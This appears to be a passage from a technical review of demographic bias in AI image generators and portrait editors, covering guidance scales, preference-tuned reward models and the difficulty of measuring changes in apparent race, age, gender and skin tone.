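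Kim and colleagues measured how the guidance scale affects gender by generating pictures of 33 occupations at five scales. In FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women in an occupation averaged 15.9 percentage points. At the most skewed scale for each occupation, an average of about 94% of the pictures showed the same gender. Changing the scale also shifted the racial mix in Stable Diffusion 3. Audits that use different guidance scales can therefore reach different conclusions about the same generator, as can audits that use different numbers of denoising steps. Papers also number the scale differently, with some calling unguided generation 0 and others calling it 1.

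Guidance strengthened some associations more than others. Kim and colleagues took 25 occupations with known American workforce figures and worded the prompt for each in four ways. In FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of the prompts for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% of those for mostly female ones. They attribute this to the generator's tendency to produce women when the prompt is blank, because guidance pushes the picture away from what a blank prompt would produce.

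The idealised formula shows how this could happen. If 60% of the people drawn without a prompt are women, and a prompt for "a baker" gives an even split without guidance, the word must multiply the odds of a man by 1.5. At a guidance scale of 4, it multiplies them by about 5, so even from a starting point of 60% women, 77% of the bakers are men. When Kim and colleagues shifted FLUX.2's blank prompt towards men, the imbalance between male and female occupations shrank, which supports their explanation.

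### When the portrait and the prompt disagree

The two settings with which InstructPix2Pix balances the portrait against the prompt are guidance scales, $s_I$ for the source portrait $c_I$ and $s_T$ for the edit prompt $c_T$:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde{\epsilon} = \;&\epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing) \\ &+ s_I\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_I, \varnothing) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing)\big] \\ &+ s_T\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_I, c_T) - \epsilon(z_t, c_I, \varnothing)\big]\end{aligned}$$

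At each step the network makes one prediction with neither input, one with the portrait alone and one with both. To train it for this, Brooks and colleagues left out the portrait in 5% of the training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. The $s_I$ term multiplies the change in the prediction when the portrait is added, and the $s_T$ term multiplies the further change when the instruction is added too.

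In the idealised reading, each scale is again a power. If the portrait favours the person's original apparent gender by $E$ to 1 and the instruction favours the other gender by $A$ to 1, then with an even starting point the odds that the original gender survives are

$$\frac{E^{\,s_I}}{A^{\,s_T}}$$

Suppose a woman asks the editor to make her an executive, with $E = 100$ and $A = 3$. Both numbers are invented, but the scales are realistic, because Brooks and colleagues set $s_T$ to 7.5 and varied $s_I$ from 1 to 2.2 in one comparison.

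| Portrait scale $s_I$ | Apparent gender survives when $s_T = 4$ | Apparent gender survives when $s_T = 7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 21% |
| 2 | 99% | 73% |

The portrait is much stronger evidence than the word, but the word outweighs it when the text scale is high enough. A control edit with no gender association has $A = 1$, which stays 1 at any text scale. With $s_I = 1.5$ and $s_T = 7.5$, her apparent gender would stay the same in 99.9% of control edits and 21% of "executive" edits. The gap is a prompt effect, and a developer could shrink or widen it by changing the two scales, without retraining the model.

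Real outcomes would be less extreme, for the same reasons that guidance is inexact in text-only generation. The size of $A$ also depends on training. It measures the association that remains when the network also has the portrait as input. If the training pairs taught the network that "make her an executive" changes a woman's clothes and not her gender, $A$ would be close to 1 and even strong guidance would do little harm. An association found in text-only generation may therefore be weaker or absent in an editor.

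### What happens when only the prompt changes

Tests that generate images from text alone can show which associations a prompt carries, but they cannot show that an editor will change anyone's face. The cleanest test changes one word and keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested the effect of changing one income word in a prompt. They asked three commercial generators for an ID-card portrait of a person in a given occupation "from a high income family", then for the same portrait with "low" in place of "high". They repeated this for 210 occupations and with a stricter version of the prompt, which specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. This produced 2,515 usable portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini model then rated each face on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ratings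 of 1 to 5 counted as light.

| Generator | Average skin tone, high income | Average skin tone, low income | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

Across all three generators, 96.4% of the high-income portraits had light skin, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. For Gemini and GPT-5, the average difference between the income groups was about one and a half steps, which is larger than the typical spread of skin tones within either group. The stricter prompt, which asked for a plain, neutral photograph, reduced the difference slightly in every generator, but the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

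All the averages, including those for low-income portraits, were on the lighter half of the scale. Maurya and colleagues did not include prompts with no mention of income, so their results cannot show whether "high income" lightens skin, "low income" darkens it, or both.

The results also depend on an AI model's judgement of skin tone, so Maurya and colleagues tested three models and 60 people on photographs with known ratings.

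| Rater | Average error, in steps | Correct when sorting into light, medium and dark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% |
| Best person | 1.20 | 72% |
| Average person | 1.46 | 59% |

GPT-5 mini did better than every person in the test. This may reflect the test conditions as much as human eyesight, since the volunteers took an online survey that they found through QR codes at a university in Munich, and each rated 108 photographs. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, so a difference of one and a half steps can be detected even with an average error of nearly one step.

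A consistent error would not cancel out. If the generators drew low-income people in dimmer light or shabbier clothes, and GPT-5 mini tended to rate such pictures as darker, its ratings would exaggerate the difference. The test on photographs of real people can't rule this out, because the portraits were synthetic. Asking people to rate a sample of the portraits would have been a useful check.

Grok had the smallest income effect but the largest skin-tone gap between its lightest and darkest occupations, at 2.90 steps compared with 2.45 for Gemini and 2.33 for GPT-5. Whether Grok looks the least or the most biased therefore depends on which words the auditor varies. The occupation gaps are weaker evidence than the income results because each generator drew only four portraits per occupation, and picking out the extremes from 210 small samples exaggerates the gap. Grok's skin tones also varied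 the most within each income group, which would widen its gap even if occupation made no difference.

Some job titles also suggest a place. Maurya and colleagues deliberately included local terms such as "boda boda driver", a motorcycle taxi driver in East Africa. Auto rickshaw drivers had the darkest skin on average, but a generator that draws them as South Asian may be responding more to the place the title suggests than to the job's status. The income comparison avoids this problem because both versions of the prompt name the same occupation.

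In the portraits, every electrician, truck driver and software engineer looked male. At least 83% of the portraits looked female for each of several other occupations, including nurse and receptionist but also lawyer and school principal. The older Stable Diffusion 2.1 had drawn nearly all its lawyers as men. The newer generators may have different training data, or their developers may have tried to correct the old pattern, perhaps by rewriting prompts. An auditor therefore can't assume that today's tools have the same stereotypes as older ones.

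Research covers age less well than race or gender. Maurya and colleagues noticed that some portraits showed children at work, mostly in Grok's output and often when the job title contained the word "helper", but they did not count these portraits.

Open generators show similar occupational patterns. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five of them on 12 occupations, generating ten pictures per occupation with each. Athletes, CEOs, developers, police officers and presidents were mostly men, while nurses, models, hairdressers and librarians were mostly women. Only teachers came close to an even split. In most occupations, most of the people shown had light skin.

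The ten pictures of each occupation came from ten different wordings, so the results don't depend on one phrase. But some wordings were less neutral than intended. Those for "model" mention make-up, jewellery and a high-fashion outfit, any of which could suggest a woman even without the job title. Ten pictures are also too few to compare generators. Even if a generator drew men and women equally often, about one in nine sets of ten pictures would show at least eight people of the same gender.

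### The objection that the pictures reflect reality

Most electricians are men, and Maurya and colleagues cite extensive research linking darker skin to worse outcomes at work and lower wealth. Someone could therefore argue that the generators depict society accurately and that the problem is inequality in society itself.

Dehdashtian and colleagues build this idea into their definition of a stereotype. A trait counts as stereotyped only to the extent that it is more common in the pictures than in reality:

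$$\Psi = \max\big(0,\; P_{\text{pictures}} - P_{\text{real}}\big)$$

By this measure, generators often exaggerate stereotypes. Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate that 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans, but turbans appeared in 38% of FLUX.1's pictures of Iranians and 69% of Stable Diffusion 3's. However, the measure depends on accurate estimates of the real shares, and some of theirs are implausible, such as the estimate that 50% of Mexicans wear a sombrero.

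Generators do not simply copy their training data either. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, asked Stable Diffusion XL for 10,000 pictures of "a person" and compared them with 88,714 images from LAION-5B, which they identify as its training data. The training images were evenly split between men and women, but 65% of the generated people were men. The share of white people fell from 63% in the training images to 47% in the output. A closer test would use only training images with "person" in the caption, since those have the most influence on what the model generates for that prompt. Still, together with the effect of guidance, the results suggest that the generator changes the proportions in its training data.

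BiasPainter's method rests on the point that even a perfectly accurate generator would have no reason to change the apparent race, age or gender of a person in a photograph. If 95% of electricians are men, that statistic helps in guessing the gender of an electrician nobody has seen. But it is irrelevant when a woman uploads a clear photograph of herself and asks how she would look as an electrician, because the photograph already shows her gender.

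The objection does help explain the source of prompt effects and their likely direction. If the associations come partly from real inequality, auditors can use employment statistics to predict that "electrician" will tend to make people look more masculine and "nurse" more feminine. Such predictions can fail, though, as the results for lawyers in the income study show.

These associations are hard to remove, partly because developers can't collect balanced pictures for every combination of words. When asked for a doctor, Stable Diffusion 3 drew a man 78% of the time, compared with 93% for its predecessor, and Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that its developers had balanced the training data. But when they asked for an Iranian doctor, it drew a man every time. An editor is most likely to change the appearance of people who differ from the usual picture of their occupation, and these are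 also the people for whom it most needs to rely on the photograph.

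## How training on human preferences changes faces

After a generator has learned from captioned pictures, developers often train it again to produce more of the pictures people like, a stage called *preference tuning*. If people tend to like pictures of certain faces, the generator can learn to draw those faces more often, whatever the prompt.

### How people's choices become a score

To collect preferences, a developer shows people two or more pictures made from the same prompt and asks which is best. A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict their answers. It takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a score $r$. The standard training method assumes that the chance of someone choosing picture A over picture B is

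$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 0.4 lead for A means that about 60% of people would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. These choices record only which picture won, so if people often chose a picture because of the face in it, the network learns to give that kind of face a high score, just as it does for sharp focus or well-drawn hands.

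Three reward models come up repeatedly in audits. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous web app users, who typed prompts and clicked on the picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated each picture's match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the pictures. For HPS (Human Preference Score), annotators also ranked pictures, giving image quality more weight than the match to the prompt.

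Developers use the scores to filter training pictures, pick the best of several outputs, tune generators and compare them with rivals. Preference tuning is now common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight generators on a popular leaderboard. Ten had been preference-tuned, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

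### How a small preference grows

Tuning usually rewards high scores but penalises the generator for moving too far from what it drew before. In the ideal case, the tuned generator draws each picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p(x)$ is the picture's original probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a generator draws two kinds of face equally often, and people choose the first kind 60% of the time when the pictures are otherwise equally good. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned generator draws the first kind 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 98%.

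By the same arithmetic as for guidance, the penalty turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. When $\beta$ is small, the second kind of face nearly disappears, although 40% of people preferred it. Real tuning stops short of this ideal, and the size of the effect depends on the method. But a reward model that predicts people's preferences quite accurately can still produce a generator far more one-sided than those people were.

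### Raising the score until the face changes

*Bias at the End of the Score* tests what happens to people in a picture when a program called ReNO raises the picture's score. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise. It calculates which small change to the noise would raise the finished picture's score, makes that change, and repeats this 100 times. The three generators tested each draw a picture in a single denoising step, which keeps the calculation manageable.

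The test needed pictures of varied people from prompts that mention neither race nor gender. Generators seldom produce such variety, so the researchers searched for starting noise that made a prompt such as "photo of a doctor" produce, say, a Black woman. They tried this for 15 occupations, four races and two genders, then ran ReNO with the same neutral prompt. They classified apparent race before and after ReNO by using CLIP to compare each picture with portraits of people who had reported their own race.

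With HPS as the reward model, 89.2% of the pictures that did not look White at the start looked White at the end. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, which scores only how well a picture matches its prompt. Nearly all the pictures that looked White at the start still looked White at the end.

The researchers also ran the program in reverse, to lower the score, and so tested whether noise chosen to produce an unusual picture is so fragile that any disturbance brings back the generator's usual White doctor. Non-White faces mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward some other faces came to look Black, so the direction of the reward matters. However, the race classifier uses CLIP and HPS is a retrained version of CLIP, so the measurement isn't fully independent of the model under test.

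The reward models also scored existing sets of synthetic faces that differed mainly in apparent race and gender. HPS and ImageReward gave White faces the highest average scores and Asian faces the lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. The effect of gender depended more on the prompt. Faces tended to score higher when their apparent gender matched that of most U.S. workers in the occupation named in the prompt.

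### Why attractive faces score highly

Mannering and colleagues studied whether such preferences come from the people who make the choices. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. The researchers then compared those two photographs, since neither came from a generator. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions asked about image quality or personal taste, though the effect was stronger for taste. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have influenced its rating.

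This could distort a leaderboard. In simulations based on the participants' choices, attractive generated faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive photographs, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller.

Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned the same preference by altering 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 celebrity photographs. "Attractive", a label from the dataset's annotators, had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference-trained models, at 0.49 to 0.68. For PickScore, "young" came second at 0.56. ImageReward showed a weaker link with attractiveness, perhaps because its annotators had to consider fidelity and the match to the prompt first. CLIP, which had no preference training,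 did not show the pattern. An edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also change its age, make-up or skin, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of attractiveness.

Mannering and colleagues then used PickScore to tune a model that generates celebrity-style faces, and compared 1,000 faces from the same seeds before and after tuning. The tuned faces looked younger and more feminine, and many that had not looked White before tuning did afterwards. The paper elsewhere describes this as a shift towards lighter skin, but the test used a race classifier and did not measure skin tone. PickScore rated every picture against the same caption, so differences between prompts can't explain the shift.

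They also ran ReNO with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPS, on 300 pictures of faces. Apparent gender changed from male to female in 61 pictures and from female to male in three, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Every face looked White both before and after, so this test provides no evidence about race. In a larger test, the prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". The predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reward model had overridden the prompt.

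The direction of the gender shift varies between studies. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, optimising for ImageReward made more than 39% of the women look like men. That study used different reward models from Mannering and colleagues, and it used prompts for people at work, whereas they used prompts only for faces. A claim that preference tuning makes people look more feminine or more masculine therefore needs to specify the reward model and the prompts.

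Faces from finished products also tend to be attractive. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. For the audit, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces alongside photographs of real people. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored above the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. On one automated measure of attractiveness, White faces scored 0.61 standard deviations above Black faces in generated pictures, compared with 0.23 in photographs.

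Alvero and colleagues could not separate the effects of preference tuning from those of training data, filtering or generator design. Their automated measures found the largest gaps mostly in older or open-weight generators and none in three recent commercial ones. Preference tuning alone can't easily explain that pattern. But human raters still found the faces from those three generators more attractive than the photographs.

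### A narrower test of skin tone

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) changed only the lightness of the skin in 210 photographs of real faces, making it lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Three models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, then scored each picture against the caption "a photo". A fourth, LAION-Aesthetics, which developers have used to select training pictures for Stable Diffusion, scored each picture without a caption.

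PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics gave the original photograph the highest score or close to it, and gave lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The drop in score was about the same size, at 1.22 times the earlier drop for PickScore and 0.81 times for LAION-Aesthetics, and neither ratio differed reliably from 1. These two models therefore seem to penalise signs of alteration anywhere in the image more than a particular skin tone. Xu calls this a *fidelity preference*.

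The title is broader than the result, because ImageReward and HPSv2 did not clearly show this pattern. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, most non-White faces turned White under these two families of reward model. HPSv2 scores barely changed with skin lightness, but small differences still affected which picture won. When Xu used HPSv2 to pick the best of four versions of a photograph, the skin in the winning picture was 4.3 degrees lighter on a standard scale than in a random choice, or about a sixth of a step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. PickScore's choices were 3.2 degrees darker.

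Xu also tested 54 generated faces and found that LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin. Choosing the version it scored highest out of four darkened the skin by 26 degrees, but the effect disappeared on real photographs. Xu concludes that tests on generated faces can misstate both the size and the direction of a bias. This warning applies to the ready-made faces in *Bias at the End of the Score*, which were synthetic. But during tuning, a reward model scores the generator's own pictures, so a bias that exists only for generated faces could still change what the generator draws.

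### Whether the three studies conflict

| Study | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bias at the End of the Score* | Anything in a generated picture that raises its score | Most non-White faces come to look White under HPS and ImageReward |
| Mannering and colleagues | One facial attribute at a time; then the generator itself | Attractive faces score higher; tuned faces look younger, more feminine and more often White |
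| Xu | Skin lightness alone | On photographs, two of four models penalise changes in both directions |

The results are compatible, and Xu says the audit neither confirms nor refutes the earlier findings about race. Apparent race also depends on hair and face shape, which Xu kept fixed, so a model could lower a photograph's score when its skin is artificially lightened and still give a higher score to an unaltered photograph of a White person.

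"Fidelity" also has a narrow meaning here. None of these models receives the person's original photograph, so they can't score whether a new picture shows the same person. A lightened portrait loses points if the change looks unnatural, but a completely redrawn White face, with matching skin, hair and features, may look natural.

One experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would take photographs of Black and White people and redraw each face twice, once with the same apparent race and once with the other. If the preference were purely for fidelity, a redrawn face would lose the same number of points whether or not its apparent race changed. If the preference were racial, changing a Black face to White would raise the score relative to the same-race version, and changing a White face to Black would lower it. Repeating the test with only the skin tone changed would show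 how much of any preference depends on skin tone. People would also need to check that the redrawn faces looked equally realistic in both directions.

### Tracing a preference through a video generator

Research on video comes closer to showing cause and effect. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender and racial bias from people's choices to reward models and then to tuned generators. When annotators chose between a man and a woman doing the same activity, they favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in the dataset behind HPSv2.0, and women for 11 of 18 in the dataset behind PickScore.

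Cai and colleagues then tuned the same video generator with different reward models. Their prompts described people doing everyday things, such as baking or reading, without mentioning gender.

| Reward model used for tuning | Gender with higher scores | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% | 93% |
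| PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% | 88% |

Training shifted apparent gender toward whichever gender the reward model scored higher. Two versions of HPS had opposite effects, so an audit needs to specify which version was used.

The recalculated shares in the table show little change in how often the generator drew White people under both versions of HPS. It already drew them almost nine times out of ten, which left little room for an increase. Black and East Asian people, about 3% of the total before tuning, disappeared entirely under both versions. The paper's own scores seem to show White over-representation falling sharply. The paper defines those scores relative to an equal share of one in seven, but they add up to zero across only the groups that appeared, so the baseline must have changed whenever a group disappeared.

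Cai and colleagues tested the cause by training two reward models on the same pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man and a woman doing the same thing. One model learned to always prefer the man, and the other to always prefer the woman. Tuning with the first raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65%. The two training sets differed only in which gender counted as better, so that preference must have caused the different results.

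### What this predicts for portrait editors

If a reward model gives young, attractive or White faces higher scores whatever the prompt, tuning an editor with it should shift faces toward those traits whatever the edit. A request for a grey background would then change faces in the same direction as a request for a professional headshot, and by a similar amount if both edits left the editor equally free to redraw the face. People whose faces already scored highly would change least.

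Some changes could also depend on the prompt, because gender scores in *Bias at the End of the Score* varied with occupation. These changes could cancel out a shift that affects every face. An editor might make everyone look slightly more feminine while the word "executive" made them look more masculine, and an auditor who tested only that word would see no change.

Researchers have shown these shifts only in generators that had no source portrait to preserve. No published experiment appears to show that preference tuning changes apparent race, age or gender in a portrait editor. Seo and colleagues, who found lighter skin in the output of three current editors, say that their results do not identify a cause. They write that finding one would require experiments that vary the training data, the tuning objectives and the way the editors generate pictures.

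Developers use human preferences to train image editors, so what they ask annotators to judge could matter a great deal. *EditReward* (2025) presents a reward model, trained on 200,000 human preferences, that can select training examples for editors. In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026), annotators saw the source image and judged two edits of it, mainly on overall quality and on how well each followed the instruction. An annotator following those criteria could choose the more flattering portrait even if it looked less like the person. *BeautyGRPO* (2026) makes flattery an explicit aim, training a reward model on people's preferences between retouched faces.

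Other rewards could counter drift. *$R^2$LR* (2026) scores edits on separate aspects, including how well they preserve the source image. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a portrait reward that covers "identity-preserving facial details", but the developers apply it when generating images from text. For editing, they describe a reward for following instructions. A preservation reward would also have to detect small changes to a face, which a general judgement of overall similarity could miss.

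Researchers could test the mechanism in an editor with three copies of one open model: one untuned, one tuned with an ordinary reward model, and one tuned with a version corrected for its bias. Mannering and colleagues have built a correction that cuts the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09 on one generator's pictures. All three copies would edit the same portraits with the same control edits and seeds. If only the copy tuned with the ordinary reward model drifted, the bias in that reward model would be the cause.

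An easier first check is to test an existing editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, which Mannering and colleagues list among the models without preference tuning. If it changes faces as much as the tuned editors do, there must be another cause.

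## Measuring a change in apparent race, age or gender

To compare two editors or two prompts, an auditor needs a way to tell whether a face has changed. People can judge by eye, but an audit may involve thousands of portraits, so most researchers use software for at least part of the work. Every method produces some false positives and misses some real changes.

### Face classifiers

A face classifier finds the face in a single picture and gives it a label for each attribute, such as "female", "Black" and "20–29". The auditor runs it on the source portrait and on the output, and records a change if the labels differ.

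Many audits use the FairFace classifier. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) trained it on 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, with seven racial groups in similar numbers. Three crowd workers labelled each face, and at least two had to agree. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped the photograph if those three disagreed too. FairFace therefore learned from faces that people found fairly easy to label, whereas an edit that moves someone halfway from one group to another produces a face that is harder to label.

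On new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, the FairFace classifier matched crowd workers' labels 96% of the time for gender, 82% for race and 54% for age. Agreement on race was 93% for White faces but 38% for Southeast Asian faces and 25% for Latino ones. If the classifier labels a Latino man White in the original photograph, it can't detect an edit that makes him look White.

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) checked FairFace on generated faces as well as photographs. To test whether emotion words change who appears in a picture, they asked eight generators for a portrait of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or just "a person", which gave them 56,000 faces to label.

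The check on generated faces used 40,000 more pictures, made with prompts that specified the person's gender, race and age. A label counted as correct if it matched the prompt. The same test was run on DeepFace, another open classifier.

| Attribute | FairFace, photographs | FairFace, generated faces | DeepFace, generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two classes) | 97% | 99% | 81% |
| Race (four classes) | 90% | 88% | 80% |
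| Age (five bands) | 73% | 71% | 37% |

Some of these errors may not be classification mistakes. If a generator draws a teenager who looks 25, FairFace's label is counted as an error even though most viewers would accept it. The photographs used for the race test have a similar problem, because their labels record how people described themselves, and some of those people may look to most viewers like members of another group. The age figure for photographs combines three collections, and for one of them the paper gives 86% in its text and 72% in a table.

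The 90% for race also depends on merging groups. FairFace often confused Latino and Indian faces, so Wei and colleagues put them into one class, "Others", along with Middle Eastern faces. Human raters also had trouble with some groups when 19 of them, who didn't know the prompts, gave their first impressions of 300 generated faces after about three seconds each. They recognised 89–97% of the White, Black and Asian faces, but labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. Merging the groups avoids many errors, but an audit that does so can't detect an edit that makes a Latino person look Middle Eastern.

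Prompts with negative emotions produced more people who looked male, White and older. With "angry", the share of men rose from 58% to 95%, and the share of people who looked 40 to 59 rose from 8% to 54%. With "disgusted", the share of White people rose from 49% to 81%. "Happy" left the balance of men and women almost unchanged.

Classifier errors are unlikely to explain shifts this large. If a classifier is right with probability $a$ for both of two groups, and one group's true share is $p$, the measured share is

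$$(1-a) + (2a-1)\,p$$

Subtracting one prompt's measured share from the other's cancels the first term and leaves the true difference multiplied by $2a-1$. At 90% accuracy, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8. Errors that occur at the same rate under both prompts can therefore make a prompt effect look smaller, but they can't create one.

Errors that vary with the prompt are more dangerous. Wei and colleagues found that FairFace correctly labelled 70% of White faces with happy expressions but 80% of those with disgusted ones. That gap could move the measured share of White people by at most 10 points, compared with a rise of 32 points. But in an audit of portrait editors, a 10-point error could be larger than the effect itself if the prompt changes the apparent race of only a few people in every hundred.

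### How often an unchanged face appears to change

Suppose an image editor changes nobody's apparent race, and a classifier with 90% accuracy labels every portrait before and after editing. With two classes, the two labels for a portrait disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the labels disagree for $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, of portraits. For gender, at 97% accuracy, they disagree for about 6%. For age, at 73% accuracy, they disagree for between 39% and 47%, depending on how often two wrong labels differ from each other, which is possible because there are five age bands.

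False alarms at this rate would outnumber the real changes. Suppose the editor changes the apparent race of 50 people in 1,000. The classifier flags 41 of them, but it also flags 171 of the 950 people whose apparent race did not change, so four out of five flags are false. An auditor who knows how the people in the source portraits describe themselves can classify only the outputs, which cuts the false alarm rate from 18% to 10%. The remaining false alarms then all look like changes away from the race the person reported.

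In practice, the errors are not independent. A classifier normally gives the same label to the same file every time, even if the label is wrong. Most errors also have a cause in the picture, such as a shadow or ambiguous features, and a nearly identical picture has the same cause. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the false alarm rate falls to

$$2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

| Correlation between errors | False race changes (90% accuracy) | False gender changes (97% accuracy) |
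|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The correlation depends on the edit. It might be 0.9 for a control edit that only replaces a wall and leaves the face almost identical, but 0.5 for a headshot edit that also changes the lighting, hair and camera angle. The audit would then find race changes in 1.8% of control edits and 9% of headshot edits, a prompt effect of about 7 percentage points, even though the editor changed nobody's apparent race. These correlations are invented, but an auditor could measure the real false alarm rate by photographing the same people in ordinary light and in a studio, then running the classifier on both sets.

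Labels also hide the size of a change. If an edit makes a 38-year-old look 22, both faces fall into the 20–39 band and the audit records no change, but a shift from 39 to 41 counts as one. A borderline face can switch race or gender labels after a trivial edit, while a more typical face can change a lot and keep its label. Where the classifier returns a score for each label, comparing the scores avoids some of these errors.

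### Brightness and skin colour

The simplest measure of skin tone is the average brightness of the pixels on the face, and BiasPainter uses a version of it. Researchers often first convert the colours to CIELAB, which separates lightness ($L^*$) from two measures of colour ($a^*$ and $b^*$). $L^*$ runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, $a^*$ from green to red, and $b^*$ from blue to yellow.

The *individual typology angle* (ITA) combines two of these numbers. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) gives the formula, in degrees, as

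$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

A higher angle means lighter skin. A face with an $L^*$ of 59 and a $b^*$ of 18 has an angle of 27°. If a brighter exposure raises $L^*$ to 64, the angle rises to 38°, although the person's skin is the same. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of skin tone in facial analysis, puts everything above 28° into its three lightest types, so the exposure alone would move this person into a lighter type. This 11° increase is larger than the 4.3° lightening that Xu found when HPSv2 picked the best version of a photograph.

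The colour of the light also changes the angle, and it can do so in opposite directions for light and dark skin. If a cooler lamp lowers $b^*$ from 18 to 12 while $L^*$ stays at 64, the angle rises from 38° to 49°, which counts as lighter. For a darker face with an $L^*$ of 40, the same change in $b^*$ lowers the angle from −29° to −40°, which counts as darker. An editor that replaced warm indoor light with neutral studio light could therefore seem to lighten light-skinned people and darken dark-skinned people, and an auditor could easily mistake that for racial bias.

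ITA also ignores $a^*$, which carries information about redness. *TrustSkin* tries lightness and hue instead, to make the measurement less sensitive to lighting and keep more of the colour information.

The result also depends on which pixels the program counts as skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) measured skin tone in a set of face photographs in four ways, some using only the cheeks and others more of the face. The same person could fall into different ITA classes depending on the method, so the researchers took a majority vote. An auditor should at least use the same method for both pictures and check that a new fringe or beard hasn't changed which parts of the face are measured.

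Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared skin lightness in photographs with direct measurements. They measured the cheeks of 345 people with a colormeter, which has its own light source, and photographed them with nine cameras on the same day. Lightness readings varied considerably between photographs of the same person, and only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings reduced the variation. For their most controlled set, they used a grey background and corrected each reading for how light the background looked. That correction doesn't work for an edited headshot, because the AI tool has generated a new background.

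The Monk Skin Tone scale relies on judgement instead of a formula. A person or a model compares the face with ten reference colours and picks the closest. Maurya and colleagues' test of 60 people and three models indicates the typical error, but raters can also disagree about what to judge. According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to rate the skin as it appeared in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to infer the tone of skin that clothes keep out of the sun. If an edit only brightened the lighting, the photographers would probably report lighter skin and those dermatologists might not. Auditors therefore need to tell raters which tone to judge.

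*Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that raters agree less about skin colour when they see only a patch of skin than when they see a portrait, because a patch gives them less context. That context can also mislead them. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues point out that a person's race affects how others perceive the colour of their face, so some of the agreement about portraits may come from shared assumptions.

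### When the prompt changes the photograph

The prompt "a professional headshot" suggests soft studio lighting, even exposure, tidy hair and perhaps make-up. Any of these could change a skin-tone reading without making the person look like a member of another group. Using more portraits or seeds won't remove this error, because it goes in the same direction each time, and neither will a control edit that changes only the background.

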